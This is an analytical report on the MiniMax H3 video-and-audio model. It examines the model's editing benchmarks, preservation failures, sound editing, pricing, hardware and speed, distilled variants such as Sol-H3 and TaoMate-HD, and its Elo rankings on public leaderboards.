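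The script also contains directions beyond the dialogue. The man shifts his weight, turns towards the horizon and strokes the lamb, and the camera slowly moves closer, although the retention section keeps the original framing. Some of these directions may describe what already happens in the source clip. Any that don't are changes H3-Context-IR has added to an edit that was supposed to affect only the speech. An editor who wants to preserve an actor's performance should check the script for such additions before generating the video.

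### The main kinds of edit

Users can combine several of these operations in one request:

| Operation | What the user adds to the source clip | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an object or background | A description or picture of the replacement | Everything else, including the movement |
| Restyle | A description, picture or clip of the style | Objects, people, movement and timing |
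| Add an effect, such as rain or fire | A description or a clip of the effect | Whatever the effect doesn't touch |
| Transfer motion | A clip of the movement | The subject's appearance and the setting |
| Change sound or speech | New lines or a description, with a recording if a particular voice matters | The picture, apart from any lip movements, and the other sounds |
| Continue the clip | A description of what happens next | Appearance, movement and sound at the join |

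### Edits from written instructions

The best comparison of H3 with other editors uses CoVEBench, a benchmark of real videos with complex written instructions. It has 626 tasks and 19 types of edit, according to *AVCodeEdit* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026). In one task, the model has to replace a group of cats with a single black cat by a truck's front wheel, change the weather to a foggy morning and pan slowly to the right.

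Shen and colleagues ran H3 on the benchmark. An AI model, Qwen3.5-122B, judged the results by answering a checklist of questions for each instruction. An edit passed only if H3 carried it out and the result looked natural. The judge also rated how well each video preserved content the instruction didn't mention.

| Model | Edits carried out | Edits that look natural | Both | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
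| Bernini | 82.8 | 80.6 | 65.3 | 89.3 |
| MiniMax H3 | 78.7 | 81.0 | 62.0 | 91.4 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 77.9 | 78.5 | 59.6 | 95.1 |
| Wan 2.7 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 56.9 | 87.9 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 76.5 | 84.5 | 55.2 | 92.7 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 75.0 | 73.7 | 53.3 | 95.7 |

H3 ranks second on the combined measure, behind Bernini, another open model, and ahead of all four commercial models. This is consistent with its first place on a public editing leaderboard in August. Seedance and Kling preserved more of the source video but completed fewer edits. The gaps are only a few points, and the scores don't all cover the same videos, because Kling's service accepted 334 of them and Seedance's accepted 410.

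H3 may be able to do better than this. The researchers gave it the plain instruction, apparently without a script from H3-Context-IR, and used 20 steps instead of the standard 50.

An editor usually needs a clip to include every requested change and leave the rest of the scene untouched. H3 made all the changes convincingly and scored at least 90 for preservation in 29.1% of cases. Lowering the preservation requirement to 50 raised the success rate only to 38.6%, so most failures involved an edit that was missing or looked unnatural. In one published example, H3 added an SUV to a real video, but the SUV drove in the opposite direction from the one requested.

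H3 also did worse on instructions with four or more edits than on those with one or two. Users could make the changes in several passes, but H3 would regenerate the whole clip each time, so small errors could build up.

The same study tested H3 on AI-generated source videos. Preservation rose to 97.1, but the combined measure for the edits fell to 40.9, probably because H3 changed too little. A model that returns the source untouched preserves everything, so a high preservation score is a good result only if the model also made the edit.

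#### Adding objects and replacing backgrounds

*Causal Dioramas* also includes results from OpenVE-Bench, where each instruction asks for a single type of edit and Gemini 2.5 Pro rates the result from 1 to 5. The paper's own system uses an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 to plan the edit, another model to prepare still images and H3 to generate the video, so its score doesn't measure H3 alone. The system scored 4.00 overall, compared with 3.96 for Bernini, 3.71 for Kling O1 and 3.62 for Runway's Aleph.

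| Type of edit | System built on H3 | Bernini | Runway Aleph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.66 | 4.29 | 3.72 |
| Camera | 4.47 | 4.18 | 4.53 |
| Change an object | 4.32 | 4.72 | 4.18 |
| Subtitles | 4.27 | 3.55 | 3.62 |
| Creative edit | 4.07 | 3.84 | 3.64 |
| Remove an object | 3.77 | 4.10 | 4.16 |
| Replace the background | 3.39 | 3.58 | 2.62 |
| Add an object | 3.32 | 3.35 | 2.78 |

Adding an object and replacing the background are among the weakest categories for all three systems, not just H3. A new object needs the right perspective, lighting and shadows, and its position in the frame must shift correctly as the camera moves. A new background should change the light on the people in front of it, which conflicts with keeping them exactly as they were.

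### Borrowing from a second video

H3 preserves much less of the source video when a second video supplies the change. *OmniXRef* (Cong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 pairs of videos. For each pair, the model had to transfer one feature, such as the lighting or a visual effect, from the reference video to the source and leave the rest of the source unchanged. Gemini 3.8 Flash compared still frames from the videos and scored the results from 0 to 5.

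| What the model had to transfer | Score | H3 | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object or background | Transfer | 3.81 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| | Preservation | 1.97 | 4.03 | 4.25 |
| Style or lighting | Transfer | 2.92 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| | Preservation | 1.75 | 3.95 | 3.02 |
| Visual effect | Transfer | 3.09 | 3.69 | 3.78 |
| | Preservation | 1.90 | 3.74 | 2.84 |

H3's videos had the highest visual quality score of the three models for object and style transfers. But they often lost parts of the source or included things from the wrong video.

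The researchers call this second problem leakage. In one of their examples, Seedance 2.5 had to copy the rain from a reference video onto a window in the source, but it also copied a potted plant. The researchers penalize leakage heavily. A clip with one clear case can score at most 1.25 for preservation, and a clip with two or more scores 0.

The overall score shows that H3 often incurred these penalties. Before any penalty, the formula is

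overall = 0.45 × transfer + 0.25 × (the lower of quality and transfer) + 0.30 × preservation

With H3's averages for style, this would give an overall score of at most 2.57. H3 actually scored 0.94, so many of the clips must have contained leaked or badly damaged content.

These results look very different from the 91.4 on CoVEBench, partly because the scales differ and the task is harder. With two videos in the sequence, H3 has to reproduce nearly all of one and take a single feature from the other. The prompts may also have contributed. When describing the models they tested, the researchers don't say whether H3 received a script that marked one video as the source and listed what to keep. They were also promoting their own model, and each category has only 25 cases on average.

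The weakness doesn't seem to come from H3's architecture. Cong and colleagues trained the Ref2VA version further on their own editing data without changing the architecture, and its preservation scores rose to 4.08 for objects and backgrounds, 4.40 for styles and 4.85 for effects.

#### Which edits do the most damage?

In this test, H3 preserved the least when it changed a style, followed by effects and then objects or backgrounds, but the gaps are small. The planning system built on H3 shows a similar pattern on CoVEBench:

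| Edits that involve | Preservation out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Style | 88.5 |
| Visual effects | 90.0 |
| Position | 90.1 |
| Camera | 92.2 |
| Background | 92.5 |
| Motion | 93.2 |
| Subject | 94.6 |

A change of style affects the whole picture, so the model has more chances to alter something by accident. It is also harder to judge. If a brick wall turns into watercolour, the judge has to decide whether a missing brick is damage or part of the style. The CoVEBench categories also overlap, because an instruction that changes both the style and the subject counts in both rows.

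### Motion transfer

To transfer motion, the user supplies one video with the person to keep and another with the movement to copy. The two people may have different proportions, stand in different places or face different ways, so H3 can't simply copy positions from the second video.

H3 is weak at copying movement into a new video, as the OmniVBench tests by Li and colleagues showed, and further training doesn't easily fix this. After Cong and colleagues trained it further, H3 scored 4.80 out of 5 for preserving the source in motion edits but only 2.14 for copying the movement. The judge compared the poses at six moments. H3 kept the right person in the right place, but often with the wrong movements. The original H3 did worse overall.

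Camera movements were easier for the retrained H3, which scored 3.75 for copying them and 4.91 for preservation. This may be partly because the training data included 1.5 million camera examples but only 100,000 motion examples. Copying a camera movement is also simpler, since a camera path applies to the whole scene and doesn't have to fit a particular body.

### Sound and speech

Edits to the picture often require edits to the sound. If a user removes a barking dog from a street scene, the barking has to go too, while the traffic and the conversation on the pavement should stay. CoVEBench doesn't cover sound, and the OmniXRef judge worked from still frames, so H3's scores on those tests apply only to the picture.

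Wen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AVE-Compass*, tested edits of both with 196 instructions for 145 videos. They published the benchmark in July, before H3's release, so their results cover only its rivals. An AI judge worked through checklists, and its answers agreed with those of people about 90% of the time. These are its scores for how well each model preserved the rest of the video:

| Model | Picture preserved | Sound preserved | Sound changed when required |
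|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.7 | 78.5 | 48.1 | 95.6% |
| HappyHorse | 74.5 | 53.3 | 74.4% |
| Seedance | 83.0 | 80.4 | 47.8% |
| Gemini Omni | 76.8 | 96.1 | 22.0% |

Wan and HappyHorse usually changed the sound but damaged much of what should have stayed the same. Gemini Omni left the soundtrack alone in most of the cases that required a change, so its score of 96.1 is less impressive than it looks.

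H3 may well have the same problem as Wan, because it regenerates the entire soundtrack as a single mix. Wen and colleagues got better results with an agent that used Wan for the picture and separate tools for sound and speech, checked each result and retried the failures. This raised sound preservation from 48.1 to 74.8. H3's joint generation may help a new voice match the lips, but separate tools may be better at preserving the original sounds.

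OmniEdit-Bench is a broader test of this kind. According to Chen and colleagues, it has 790 tasks and 79 types of edit, including changes to audio.

If only the picture needs to change, the editor can avoid the problem by putting the original soundtrack back on the edited clip. This works as long as H3 keeps the timing of the action. It doesn't help with new dialogue, which isn't on the original track.

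### Continuing a clip

MiniMax's model card doesn't list continuation as a separate mode, but H3-Base's two versions offer two ways to do it.

The first way to extend a clip is to save its last frame and give it to FL2VA as the first frame of a new clip. The picture matches closely at the join. But a single frame doesn't show movement, so a ball in mid-air could be rising or falling. The frame also has no sound, so H3 has no voices to match when the characters speak. If a woman has turned her back by the last frame, H3 has to generate her face without a reference when she turns round again.

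The second method is to give the whole clip to Ref2VA as a reference and describe what happens next. H3 then has the ball's path, the voices and the woman's face, but the new video may not start exactly where the clip stopped. Combining the two methods would be ideal, but MiniMax's online service doesn't allow it.

With either method, each continuation lasts 4 to 15 seconds. To make a longer scene, the user has to extend the new clip in turn, so H3 works from its own output. A small change in a face or a wall colour can carry over into the next clip and grow. Reference pictures of the characters should help with the second method, because the pictures stay the same in every round.

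An extended video can also fail because the next event makes no sense, even when the join is smooth. Zhao and colleagues often found this problem in their study.

### How exact is the copy?

CoVEBench's preservation score depends on whether the judge recognises the same scene. Some professional work, such as cutting out the edited part and placing it over the original footage, also requires the pixels to line up.

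*QASK-Edit* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) measured this on FiVE-Bench, a set of short editing tasks, by comparing only the regions that should have stayed the same.

| Editor | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| UniEdit-Flow | 25.16 dB | 0.753 |
| StreamEdit | 23.42 dB | 0.745 |
| MiniMax H3 | 12.92 dB | 0.502 |

H3's result corresponds to a typical error of about 23% of the full brightness range, compared with 6 or 7% for the other two. H3's autoencoder reached 32.44 dB in the test by Kirillov and colleagues, so it can't account for much of this error, and most of it must come from generating the clip again.

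But this test is far from normal use. To fit H3 on their hardware, the researchers ran it at 256 by 256 pixels with its weights rounded to 8 bits, while the other editors mostly worked at 832 by 480. At that resolution, each time step has only 64 visual tokens, compared with 1,008 in a widescreen 768p clip. H3's results on IVEBench, a second set of editing tasks, also suggest that the setup didn't suit it. Its score rose from 0.51 to 0.61 when the researchers replaced part of its attention with approximations, which would normally be expected to make results slightly worse. PSNR is also a harsh measure here, because it counts a slight shift in framing as a large error even if a viewer wouldn't notice it.

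Shen and colleagues found a way to tie H3 more closely to the source. Their program draws a straight path from the source video's latents, *z*, to a fixed sample of random noise, *ε*. At noise level *σ*ᵢ, the point on the path is

*z*ᵢ = (1 − *σ*ᵢ)*z* + *σ*ᵢ*ε*

H3's own steps wouldn't follow this path exactly. At each step, the program records the difference, *o*ᵢ, between the next point on the path and the point H3 would have reached. If H3 starts from *ε* again and the program adds these corrections, the result is exactly the source latents. To make an edit, the program changes the description from *c* to *c*′ and keeps the corrections:

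*z*′ᵢ₊₁ = *z*′ᵢ + (*σ*ᵢ₊₁ − *σ*ᵢ) *v*(*z*′ᵢ, *σ*ᵢ, *c*′) + *o*ᵢ

Here *v* is H3's estimate of the direction to move in. The stored corrections pull the video towards the source, while the new description pulls it towards the edit.

The description also has to change in the right places. The agent lists the objects in the video, their movements and how they depend on each other. If the user wants a player to shoot instead of passing, the agent also updates the parts of the description that depended on the pass.

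On CoVEBench, the full system scored 79.8 for edits that were both complete and natural, and 93.5 for preservation. Without the recovered noise and corrections, the scores fell to 73.2 and 88.9. When the agent changed only the thing named in the instruction, the preservation score was almost unchanged at 93.6, but the editing score fell to 68.9. The full method takes about 2.3 times as much GPU time as editing with H3 directly, not counting the agent.

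## Price, speed and hardware

In early December 2026, MiniMax charged $0.13 per second of 2K video and $0.08 per second at 768p. It also sold cheaper versions of H3, some of which come from other companies:

| Version | Price per second | 15-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| H3 at 2K | $0.13 | $1.95 |
| H3 at 768p | $0.08 | $1.20 |
| H3 Highspeed at 768p | $0.06 | $0.90 |
| H3 Lite at 768p | $0.04 | $0.60 |
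| MachGen's version at 2K, without references | $0.10 | $1.50 |
| Nunchux AI's version at 768p | $0.03 | $0.45 |

MiniMax recommends Lite for trying out ideas and making clips in bulk. The price list has no quality scores, so customers have to test for themselves how much quality they lose with a cheaper version.

Input files can add to the bill. Recordings and the first five images are free, and each further image costs $0.04 with standard H3. Input video costs as much per second as the output, so editing a 15-second clip at 2K costs $3.90, twice the price of generating one from text.

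Drafting at 768p saves some money. In August, Atlas Cloud listed MiniMax's price for regenerating a 768p clip at 2K as $0.05 per second. At that rate, five 15-second drafts and a 2K version of the best one cost $6.75, compared with $9.75 for five attempts at 2K. MiniMax charges again for any input files when it regenerates the clip.

### Does 2K cost less than a third of what rivals charge?

At launch, MiniMax said that H3's 2K video costs less than a third as much as mainstream models. Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, from a benchmarking firm, listed these prices in August 2026:

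| Model | Price per minute | H3's price as a share of it | H3's price per pixel as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | $7.80 | – | – |
| Gemini Omni Flash | $6.00 | 130% | 73% |
| Wan 2.7 | $9.00 | 87% | 49% |
| Seedance 2.0, 720p | $9.07 | 86% | 21% |
| Kling 3.0, 1080p | $20.16 | 39% | 22% |
| Veo 3.1 | $24.00 | 32.5% | 18% |

When prices are compared per minute, the claim barely holds against Veo 3.1 and fails against the other models. H3 costs slightly less than Seedance 2.0 and more than Gemini Omni Flash.

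Resolution greatly changes the comparison. According to a footnote, the prices are for 1080p, but the Seedance entry is for 720p, and H3 has no 1080p setting, so its $7.80 is the 2K price (60 times $0.13). A widescreen 2K frame has four times as many pixels as a 720p frame and 1.8 times as many as a 1080p frame. The last column adjusts for pixel count, assuming that Gemini, Wan and Veo charge these prices for 1080p. Per pixel, H3 costs about a fifth as much as Seedance, Kling and Veo, so MiniMax's claim is fair for those three but not for Gemini or Wan.

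For customers who don't need the extra pixels, such as those making video for phones, it makes more sense to compare H3's 768p price with rivals' 720p prices. At $4.80 a minute, H3 costs about half as much as Seedance 2.0 and just under a third as much as Kling 3.0, which costs $15.60. The table doesn't include Seedance 2.5 or Kling 4.0.

### How much memory H3 needs

People who download H3-Base avoid the per-second charge but need powerful hardware. The download contains two versions of the Transformer, FL2VA and Ref2VA, and the text encoder and two autoencoders they share. It doesn't include H3-Context-IR or the 2K module.

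Each Transformer has 33 billion parameters. At the standard precision of two bytes per parameter, that comes to 66 GB, which matches the sizes vLLM reports:

| Component | Size |
|---|---|
| One version of the Transformer | 66.3 GB |
| Text encoder | 51.5 GB |
| Picture autoencoder | about 10 GB |
| Sound autoencoder | about 0.6 GB |
| Total with one version | about 128 GB |
| Total with both versions | about 195 GB |

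About 13 billion of the Transformer's parameters belong to AdaLN, whose results a program can calculate in advance. Li, Yu and colleagues, the NVIDIA researchers behind Sol-H3, did this and replaced 26 GB of weights with a table of about 1.5 GB, cutting the total for one version to roughly 104 GB. The change also saves time, because the chip no longer has to read those 26 GB at every step.

The text encoder is nearly as large as the Transformer but runs only at the start, for about 0.2 seconds on four B300 chips. A program can therefore move it out of graphics memory before the Transformer begins. vLLM's setup for a single graphics card does this, provided the computer has enough ordinary memory to hold the parts of the model that aren't in use.

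Even without AdaLN, the Transformer is too big for an RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory. One solution is to keep some of its blocks on the card and stream the rest from the computer's main memory at every step. vLLM gives settings for doing this with two RTX 5090s or two RTX 4090s. The calculations stay the same, so the picture doesn't get worse, but the computer needs about 384 GB of main memory and the transfers take time.

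The other solution is to round the weights to fewer bits, which saves memory but changes the output. Li, Yu and colleagues cut the Transformer to about 25 GB with 8-bit weights and the text encoder to about 16 GB with mostly 4-bit weights. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, can't run the model without such rounding. Its processor and graphics chip share 128 GB of memory, so moving weights from one to the other frees no memory.

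### How long a clip takes

These times are for the original H3 with all 49 runs of the Transformer. The B300 and MI300X figures come from vLLM, and the rest come from Li, Yu and colleagues.

| Hardware | Clip | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Eight NVIDIA B300s | 15 s at 1344 × 768 | 1 min 53 s |
| Four NVIDIA B300s | 8.7 s at 1248 × 768 | 1 min 27 s |
| Four AMD MI300Xs | 8.7 s at 1344 × 768 | 4 min 27 s |
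| One NVIDIA GB200 | 5 s at 1344 × 768 | 2 min 10 s |
| One RTX 5090 | 5 s at 1344 × 768 | 17 min 25 s |
| One DGX Spark | 5 s at 1344 × 768 | 29 min |

Because of attention, longer clips take disproportionately more time. On eight GB200s, a 5-second clip takes 18 seconds and a 15-second clip takes 100.

Reference images and videos slow H3 down for the same reason. In tests by Li, Yu and colleagues, one reference image made the Transformer take 1.7 times as long, and one reference video 2.8 times as long. That may be why MiniMax charges for input video by the second. With two reference videos, vLLM took 13 minutes to generate a 15-second clip on four B300s.

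H3 can also run on a laptop. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *PipeNetwork/minimax-h3-mlx*, ran an 8-bit version on a MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip. He downloaded about 115 GB of files and asked for a rainbow-coloured skunk leaping over a mossy log in a supermarket. Generating the video took just under 45 minutes. He found the result impressive, but the soundtrack was speech-like gibberish, which he attributed to not describing any sound in the prompt.

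In *how much better is the cloud version of h3?*, the forum user BrokeAmerican reports that an RTX 4090 took 15 minutes to generate a 15-second clip at 0.6 megapixels, a little over half the size of a 768p frame. An 11-second clip at 0.5 megapixels took eight minutes. The user also found that an RTX 3090 takes almost twice as long. These times are so much better than the RTX 5090's in the table that the user probably ran a version with fewer steps.

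### Cutting the number of steps

The most effective way to speed up H3 is to run the Transformer fewer times. Simply making larger jumps from noise to video gives poor results, so developers use distillation, which trains a copy of the model (the student) to cover in a few jumps what the original (the teacher) covers in many.

*Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* describes one method, which its developers used to cut H3 to eight runs. The student starts from a noisy clip *x* and predicts a single direction *v* for a jump of length Δ. The training program then picks a random point along that jump:

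*x*′ = *x* − *τ*Δ*v*, with *τ* between 0 and 1

It runs the teacher at *x*′ and changes the student's weights to reduce the gap between the two directions:

error = ‖*v* − *v*_teacher(*x*′)‖

Over many such points, the student learns a direction that suits the whole jump. This works well if the teacher's path is fairly straight, but if it bends sharply, the teacher's directions conflict and the quality of the student's videos can rise and fall during training, as it did with an older Wan model. The researchers therefore add a small network to model the bend during training and discard it afterward. They also push the student away from the teacher's weaker predictions.

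The same method produced a four-step version of the image generator FLUX.1-dev that beat the 50-step original on two benchmarks, so fewer steps don't always mean worse results. This result doesn't show how the eight-step H3 compares with its teacher.

vLLM has timed two other families of distilled H3 models on eight B300s. The Turbo test used fixed first and last frames, while FastH3 worked from text alone.

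| Version | Runs of the Transformer | Time for a 15-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Original H3 | 49 | 113 s |
| Lightx2v's Turbo | 4 | 16.5 s |
| FastH3 | 4 | 14.2 s |
| FastH3 with sparse attention | 4 | 10.8 s |

The last two generate video faster than it plays. With Turbo, removing the noise took about 9 seconds instead of 105, nearly twelve times faster. The whole request was only 6.8 times faster, because decoding the video and writing the file take the same time regardless of the number of denoising steps.

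#### What fewer steps cost in quality

There is little evidence on how much worse the distilled versions of H3 are than the original. Li, Yu and colleagues compared distilled versions in 3,000 pairings, but only with others that used the same number of steps. Their results can help users choose between those versions but don't show how any of them compares with the original. An AI judge assessed every pair using 16 still frames from each video, without sound. People, who could hear the sound, rated only some of the pairs.

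*TaoMate-HD* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. It tested the original H3 alongside VDN, which uses eight steps and a form of attention that needs less computation. The version tested was probably VDN's official one for H3. VDN generated 2.21 frames per second on eight chips, compared with 0.40 for the original. Both got the same score for visual realism. VDN's speech was nearly as accurate, with errors in 3.59% of characters instead of 3.42%, and its lip-sync score was slightly higher. On these measures, using eight steps barely reduced quality, though the test clips mostly showed presenters talking and may not reveal problems with fast or complicated motion.

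Many distilled versions come as a LoRA, a set of extra weights that can be merged into the main model to save time. But the changes can be so small that 16-bit rounding erases them. Li, Yu and colleagues inspected six parts of the model and found that rounding erased 86 to 94% of the changes there. In their example, a girl meets a dinosaur that sneezes butterflies. Merging changed the girl's hairstyle and the dinosaur's appearance, and left grid-like colour patterns around the butterflies. Keeping the extra weights separate avoided these problems but took 3 to 6% longer.

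Caching keeps all the steps but reuses some earlier calculations. In vLLM's test, it cut the time spent removing noise by 30%, but the output differed from the normal output, with a similarity of 0.83 on the SSIM scale, where 1 means identical. vLLM leaves caching off by default.

### Sol-H3

Li, Yu and colleagues built Sol-H3 by combining distillation with sparse attention, 8-bit arithmetic and faster decoding. It generates a five-second clip with sound in 1.434 seconds on eight GB200s, about 3.5 times faster than the clip plays. The original H3 takes 18.25 seconds on the same chips. For a 15-second clip, Sol-H3 cuts the time from 99.5 seconds to 6.1.

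These figures are for text-only requests at 1344 by 768, all with the same prompt and starting noise. They exclude the time taken to load the model, warm up and write the video file, so a customer would wait longer.

Cutting the Transformer's runs from 49 to four should make it about twelve times faster, so most of the gain comes from distillation. But decoding on eight chips originally took 1.16 seconds, which would have been most of the total time. The researchers cut this to 0.36 seconds, mainly by processing several tiles of the picture together.

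The "recursive self-improvement" in the paper's title is a loop that automatically tries changes to the low-level code, times them and checks the numerical results. It doesn't retrain H3 or make it more capable. People designed the larger changes, such as the two-model version for smaller systems.

#### The version with LTX-2.5

The researchers generated video faster on a single chip by adding a second video model, Lightricks' LTX-2.5. H3 makes a draft at 672 by 384 in four steps that sets the layout, movement and soundtrack. A small network doubles the size of the draft's latents, another translates them into the form LTX-2.5 uses, and LTX-2.5 adds detail at 1344 by 768 in three more steps. The translation takes 63 milliseconds on an H100, compared with 12.7 seconds for decoding the draft into pixels and re-encoding it.

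| Hardware | Original H3, 5-second clip | H3 with LTX-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One GB200 | 152.3 s | 6.9 s |
| One RTX 5090 | 1,045.4 s | 39.8 s |
| One DGX Spark | 1,740.8 s | 56.2 s |

The paper also gives 6.2 seconds for the GB200, without explaining the difference. On the RTX 5090, the text encoder accounts for 13.6 of the 39.8 seconds. It runs for only half a second of that time, and the rest is spent loading and unloading it for every request, because the card can't hold everything at once.

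Li, Yu and colleagues published no quality scores for the finished videos. The differences in their sample frames are minor, but they acknowledge that the two-model version can alter the scene. Fine detail is the most likely weakness, because LTX-2.5 receives only the draft and a fixed request for clean, cinematic detail, not the user's prompt. If the draft is too small to show the date on a coffee bottle, the date LTX-2.5 produces is a guess, as it would be with an ordinary upscaler.

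Sound also needs to be checked separately. While developing their sparse attention, the researchers found that in one case the version with the best picture score had badly degraded dialogue. They now keep full attention for the text and sound tokens.

### TaoMate-HD

TaoMate-HD adapts H3 to generate digital presenters who can talk for an hour. Gan, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, trained it from H3's FL2VA version on 10,000 examples. It generates video in short segments, each with two runs at low resolution and one at about 768p. It can start the next segment's low-resolution runs before it finishes the current segment.

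The researchers compared it with the original H3 on 100 scripts for videos one to ten minutes long. H3 had to build these videos from five-second clips, using a frame from each clip to start the next.

| Measure | Original H3 | TaoMate-HD |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per second on eight NVIDIA H20s | 0.40 | 8.99 |
| Characters spoken wrongly | 3.42% | 21.28% |
| Lip-sync score (higher is better) | 7.57 | 6.72 |
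| Visual realism | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Steadiness of colour and brightness | 0.673 | 0.928 |

At these speeds, H3 takes an hour to generate a minute of video, and TaoMate-HD takes 2 minutes and 40 seconds. This 22-fold difference somewhat overstates TaoMate-HD's advantage, because only H3's time includes processing the prompt and writing the file. TaoMate-HD is still well short of the 24 frames per second needed for live video on these chips.

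TaoMate-HD's main drawback is its speech. About one character in five is wrong, compared with one in 29 for H3, which would be a serious problem for a presenter reading out prices. But TaoMate-HD's colours and brightness stay much steadier over a long video.

### H3-World: adapting H3 to game controls

Because H3's weights are open, people can also train it to do new things. In *H3-World*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained it to follow game controls using 7,872 short gameplay clips, adjusting only 0.199% of its parameters. Their program turns each key press into a phrase such as "camera pans right slowly" and links it to the matching fraction of a second in the video.

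The original H3 can follow a single camera direction for a whole clip but has trouble when the direction changes. In one test, the camera had to pan sharply left and then sharply right. The researchers measured how far the picture shifted sideways, with positive numbers for a pan to the left. H3 scored 0.0 in the first part and −17.3 in the second, so it missed the first pan. H3-World scored +52.7 and −106.0. H3-World also followed a combination of movements that never appeared together in its training data.

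H3-World generates fixed clips of about five seconds at 832 by 480, still takes 50 steps, and needs all the key presses in advance, so it isn't yet a playable game. Much of the evidence is selected examples.

### Licence and moderation

MiniMax's licence for the weights reportedly excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Users have to request access through the model card before they can download H3, and anyone in those places can check the current licence on the card first.

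MiniMax's hosted service reviews content and can block a video. When this happens, MiniMax's video platform, Hailuo AI, refunds the credits under payment terms from July 2025, a year before H3, according to Atlas Cloud. For the downloaded model, vLLM's list of components includes no separate content filter, so a company that offers H3 from its own servers would probably have to add one. The model may still be limited in what it can generate if MiniMax left certain material out of the training data.

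## Rankings from blind votes

Artificial Analysis and Arena run two well-known public rankings of video models. Both sites show people two clips without naming the models and ask which is better. H3 took first place on one list at each site within a week of its release. It has since dropped to eleventh on one of Arena's lists because newer models ranked above it, although its score there is almost the same as in August.

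### How the two sites collect votes

Anyone can vote on Arena. A visitor types any prompt they like, with or without an image, and two anonymous models each make a clip from it. The visitor watches both and picks one. By December 1, 2026, Arena had counted about 984,000 votes for text-to-video and 2.7 million for image-to-video.

Artificial Analysis writes its own prompts and chooses its own voters. The early December version of its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes 1,000 prompts for text-to-video with sound. They cover ten kinds of use, such as advertising and architecture, and ten abilities, such as physics, camera control and lip sync. The company makes the prompts hard because the best models all handle simple requests well.

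Artificial Analysis screens its voters. They wear headphones, switch between the two clips in a single player, and can't vote until each clip has played for at least eight seconds. Next to the clips, they see short hints about what the prompt is meant to test. About one pair in five is a check with an answer nearly everyone agrees on, and the company throws out all votes from a session that fails these checks.

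Artificial Analysis keeps separate rankings for text-to-video, image-to-video and editing, each with and without sound. In image-to-video, the input picture is the first frame of the clip.

### From votes to Elo scores

Both sites use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for comparing things in pairs. It gives each video model a strength, *s*, and assumes that

chance that voters prefer A to B = *s*_A ÷ (*s*_A + *s*_B)

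A program then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Two models' scores can therefore be compared even if voters rarely saw the two side by side, as long as both were matched against some of the same models.

An Elo score expresses the same strength on a logarithmic scale, *R* = 400 × log₁₀ *s*, plus a constant. If A's score is *d* points above B's, the first formula becomes

chance that voters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d* ÷ 400))

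According to Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 vs Veo 3.1*, H3 had 1,238 points on Artificial Analysis' list for text-to-video with sound on August 6, and Google's Veo 3.1 had 1,093. For that 145-point gap, the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−145 ÷ 400)), or about 0.70, so about seven in ten voters should prefer H3's clip.

A small rating gap corresponds to a nearly even split of votes. On August 24, Seedance 2.0 led H3 by seven points in image-to-video, so it should win about 51 out of 100 votes against H3 (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−7 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.51).

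The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a site could add 500 points to every model's score without changing any prediction. Each site picks its own zero point. H3 scores a few hundred points higher on Arena than on Artificial Analysis, but that doesn't mean Arena's voters like it more.

This also makes the "95% of the frontier score" label that Arena gave H3 in December misleading. The figure is H3's text-to-video score of 1,456 divided by the leader's 1,541. By the Elo formula, H3 would win only 38% of votes against the leader, though the label makes them sound nearly equal.

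### H3's first month

At launch, H3 ranked first in video editing on Artificial Analysis, second in text-to-video and third in image-to-video, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Zhidongxi (智东西) gave its editing score as 1,130 on August 3, on the list with sound. Three days later, Atlas Cloud recorded the scores on all three lists with sound:

| Artificial Analysis list, August 6 | H3's place | H3 | Gemini Omni Flash |
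|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video | 2nd | 1,238 ± 9 | 1,243 ± 7 |
| Image-to-video | 3rd | 1,189 ± 10 | 1,191 ± 9 |
| Editing | 1st | 1,132 ± 6 | 1,123 ± 5 |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far off a score could be because the number of votes is limited. In the first two rows, the gap is far smaller than the margins, so the models are tied. In editing, H3 was probably ahead, even though the intervals overlap slightly. Its lead was nine points, and the margin for the difference is √(6² + 5²), or about 7.8 points, if the two errors are independent. With a nine-point lead, H3 would still be expected to win only 51% of votes.

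In editing, H3 led fifth-placed Seedance 2.0 by roughly 93 points. Atlas Cloud reports that MiniMax announced a 93-point lead over second place, which is much bigger than H3's actual lead.

MiniMax's model led Arena's image-to-video ranking on August 5, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost. 0dev's *MiniMax-H3 Ties for Third in Text-to-Video Arena Benchmark* reports that H3 scored 1,455 in text-to-video, three points behind Meta's Muse Video. The next open model was more than 283 points behind H3, so H3 would beat it in about 84% of votes.

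By August 24, H3 had moved up to second in image-to-video on Artificial Analysis. Its score had dropped five points to 1,184 ± 9, while Gemini Omni Flash's had dropped nine. Seedance 2.0 led with 1,191 ± 7. The site gave possible ranks of first to third for H3, first or second for Seedance, and second or third for Gemini.

#### How much sound matters

Artificial Analysis also ranks clips without their soundtracks, which gives a rough idea of how much sound contributes to H3's results. These are H3's leads in image-to-video on August 24, where a minus sign means H3 was behind:

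| Rival | Without sound | With sound |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.5 | +18 | +73 |
| Seedance 2.0 | +9 | −7 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | −19 | +2 |

H3's predicted share of votes against Grok rises from 53% to 60% when people can hear the clips. Sound also seems to help H3 against Gemini, but not against Seedance. Most of these differences are small, and the two lists draw on different sets of votes, so only the Grok result is large enough to take seriously.

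#### Did Wan 3.0 take first place in editing?

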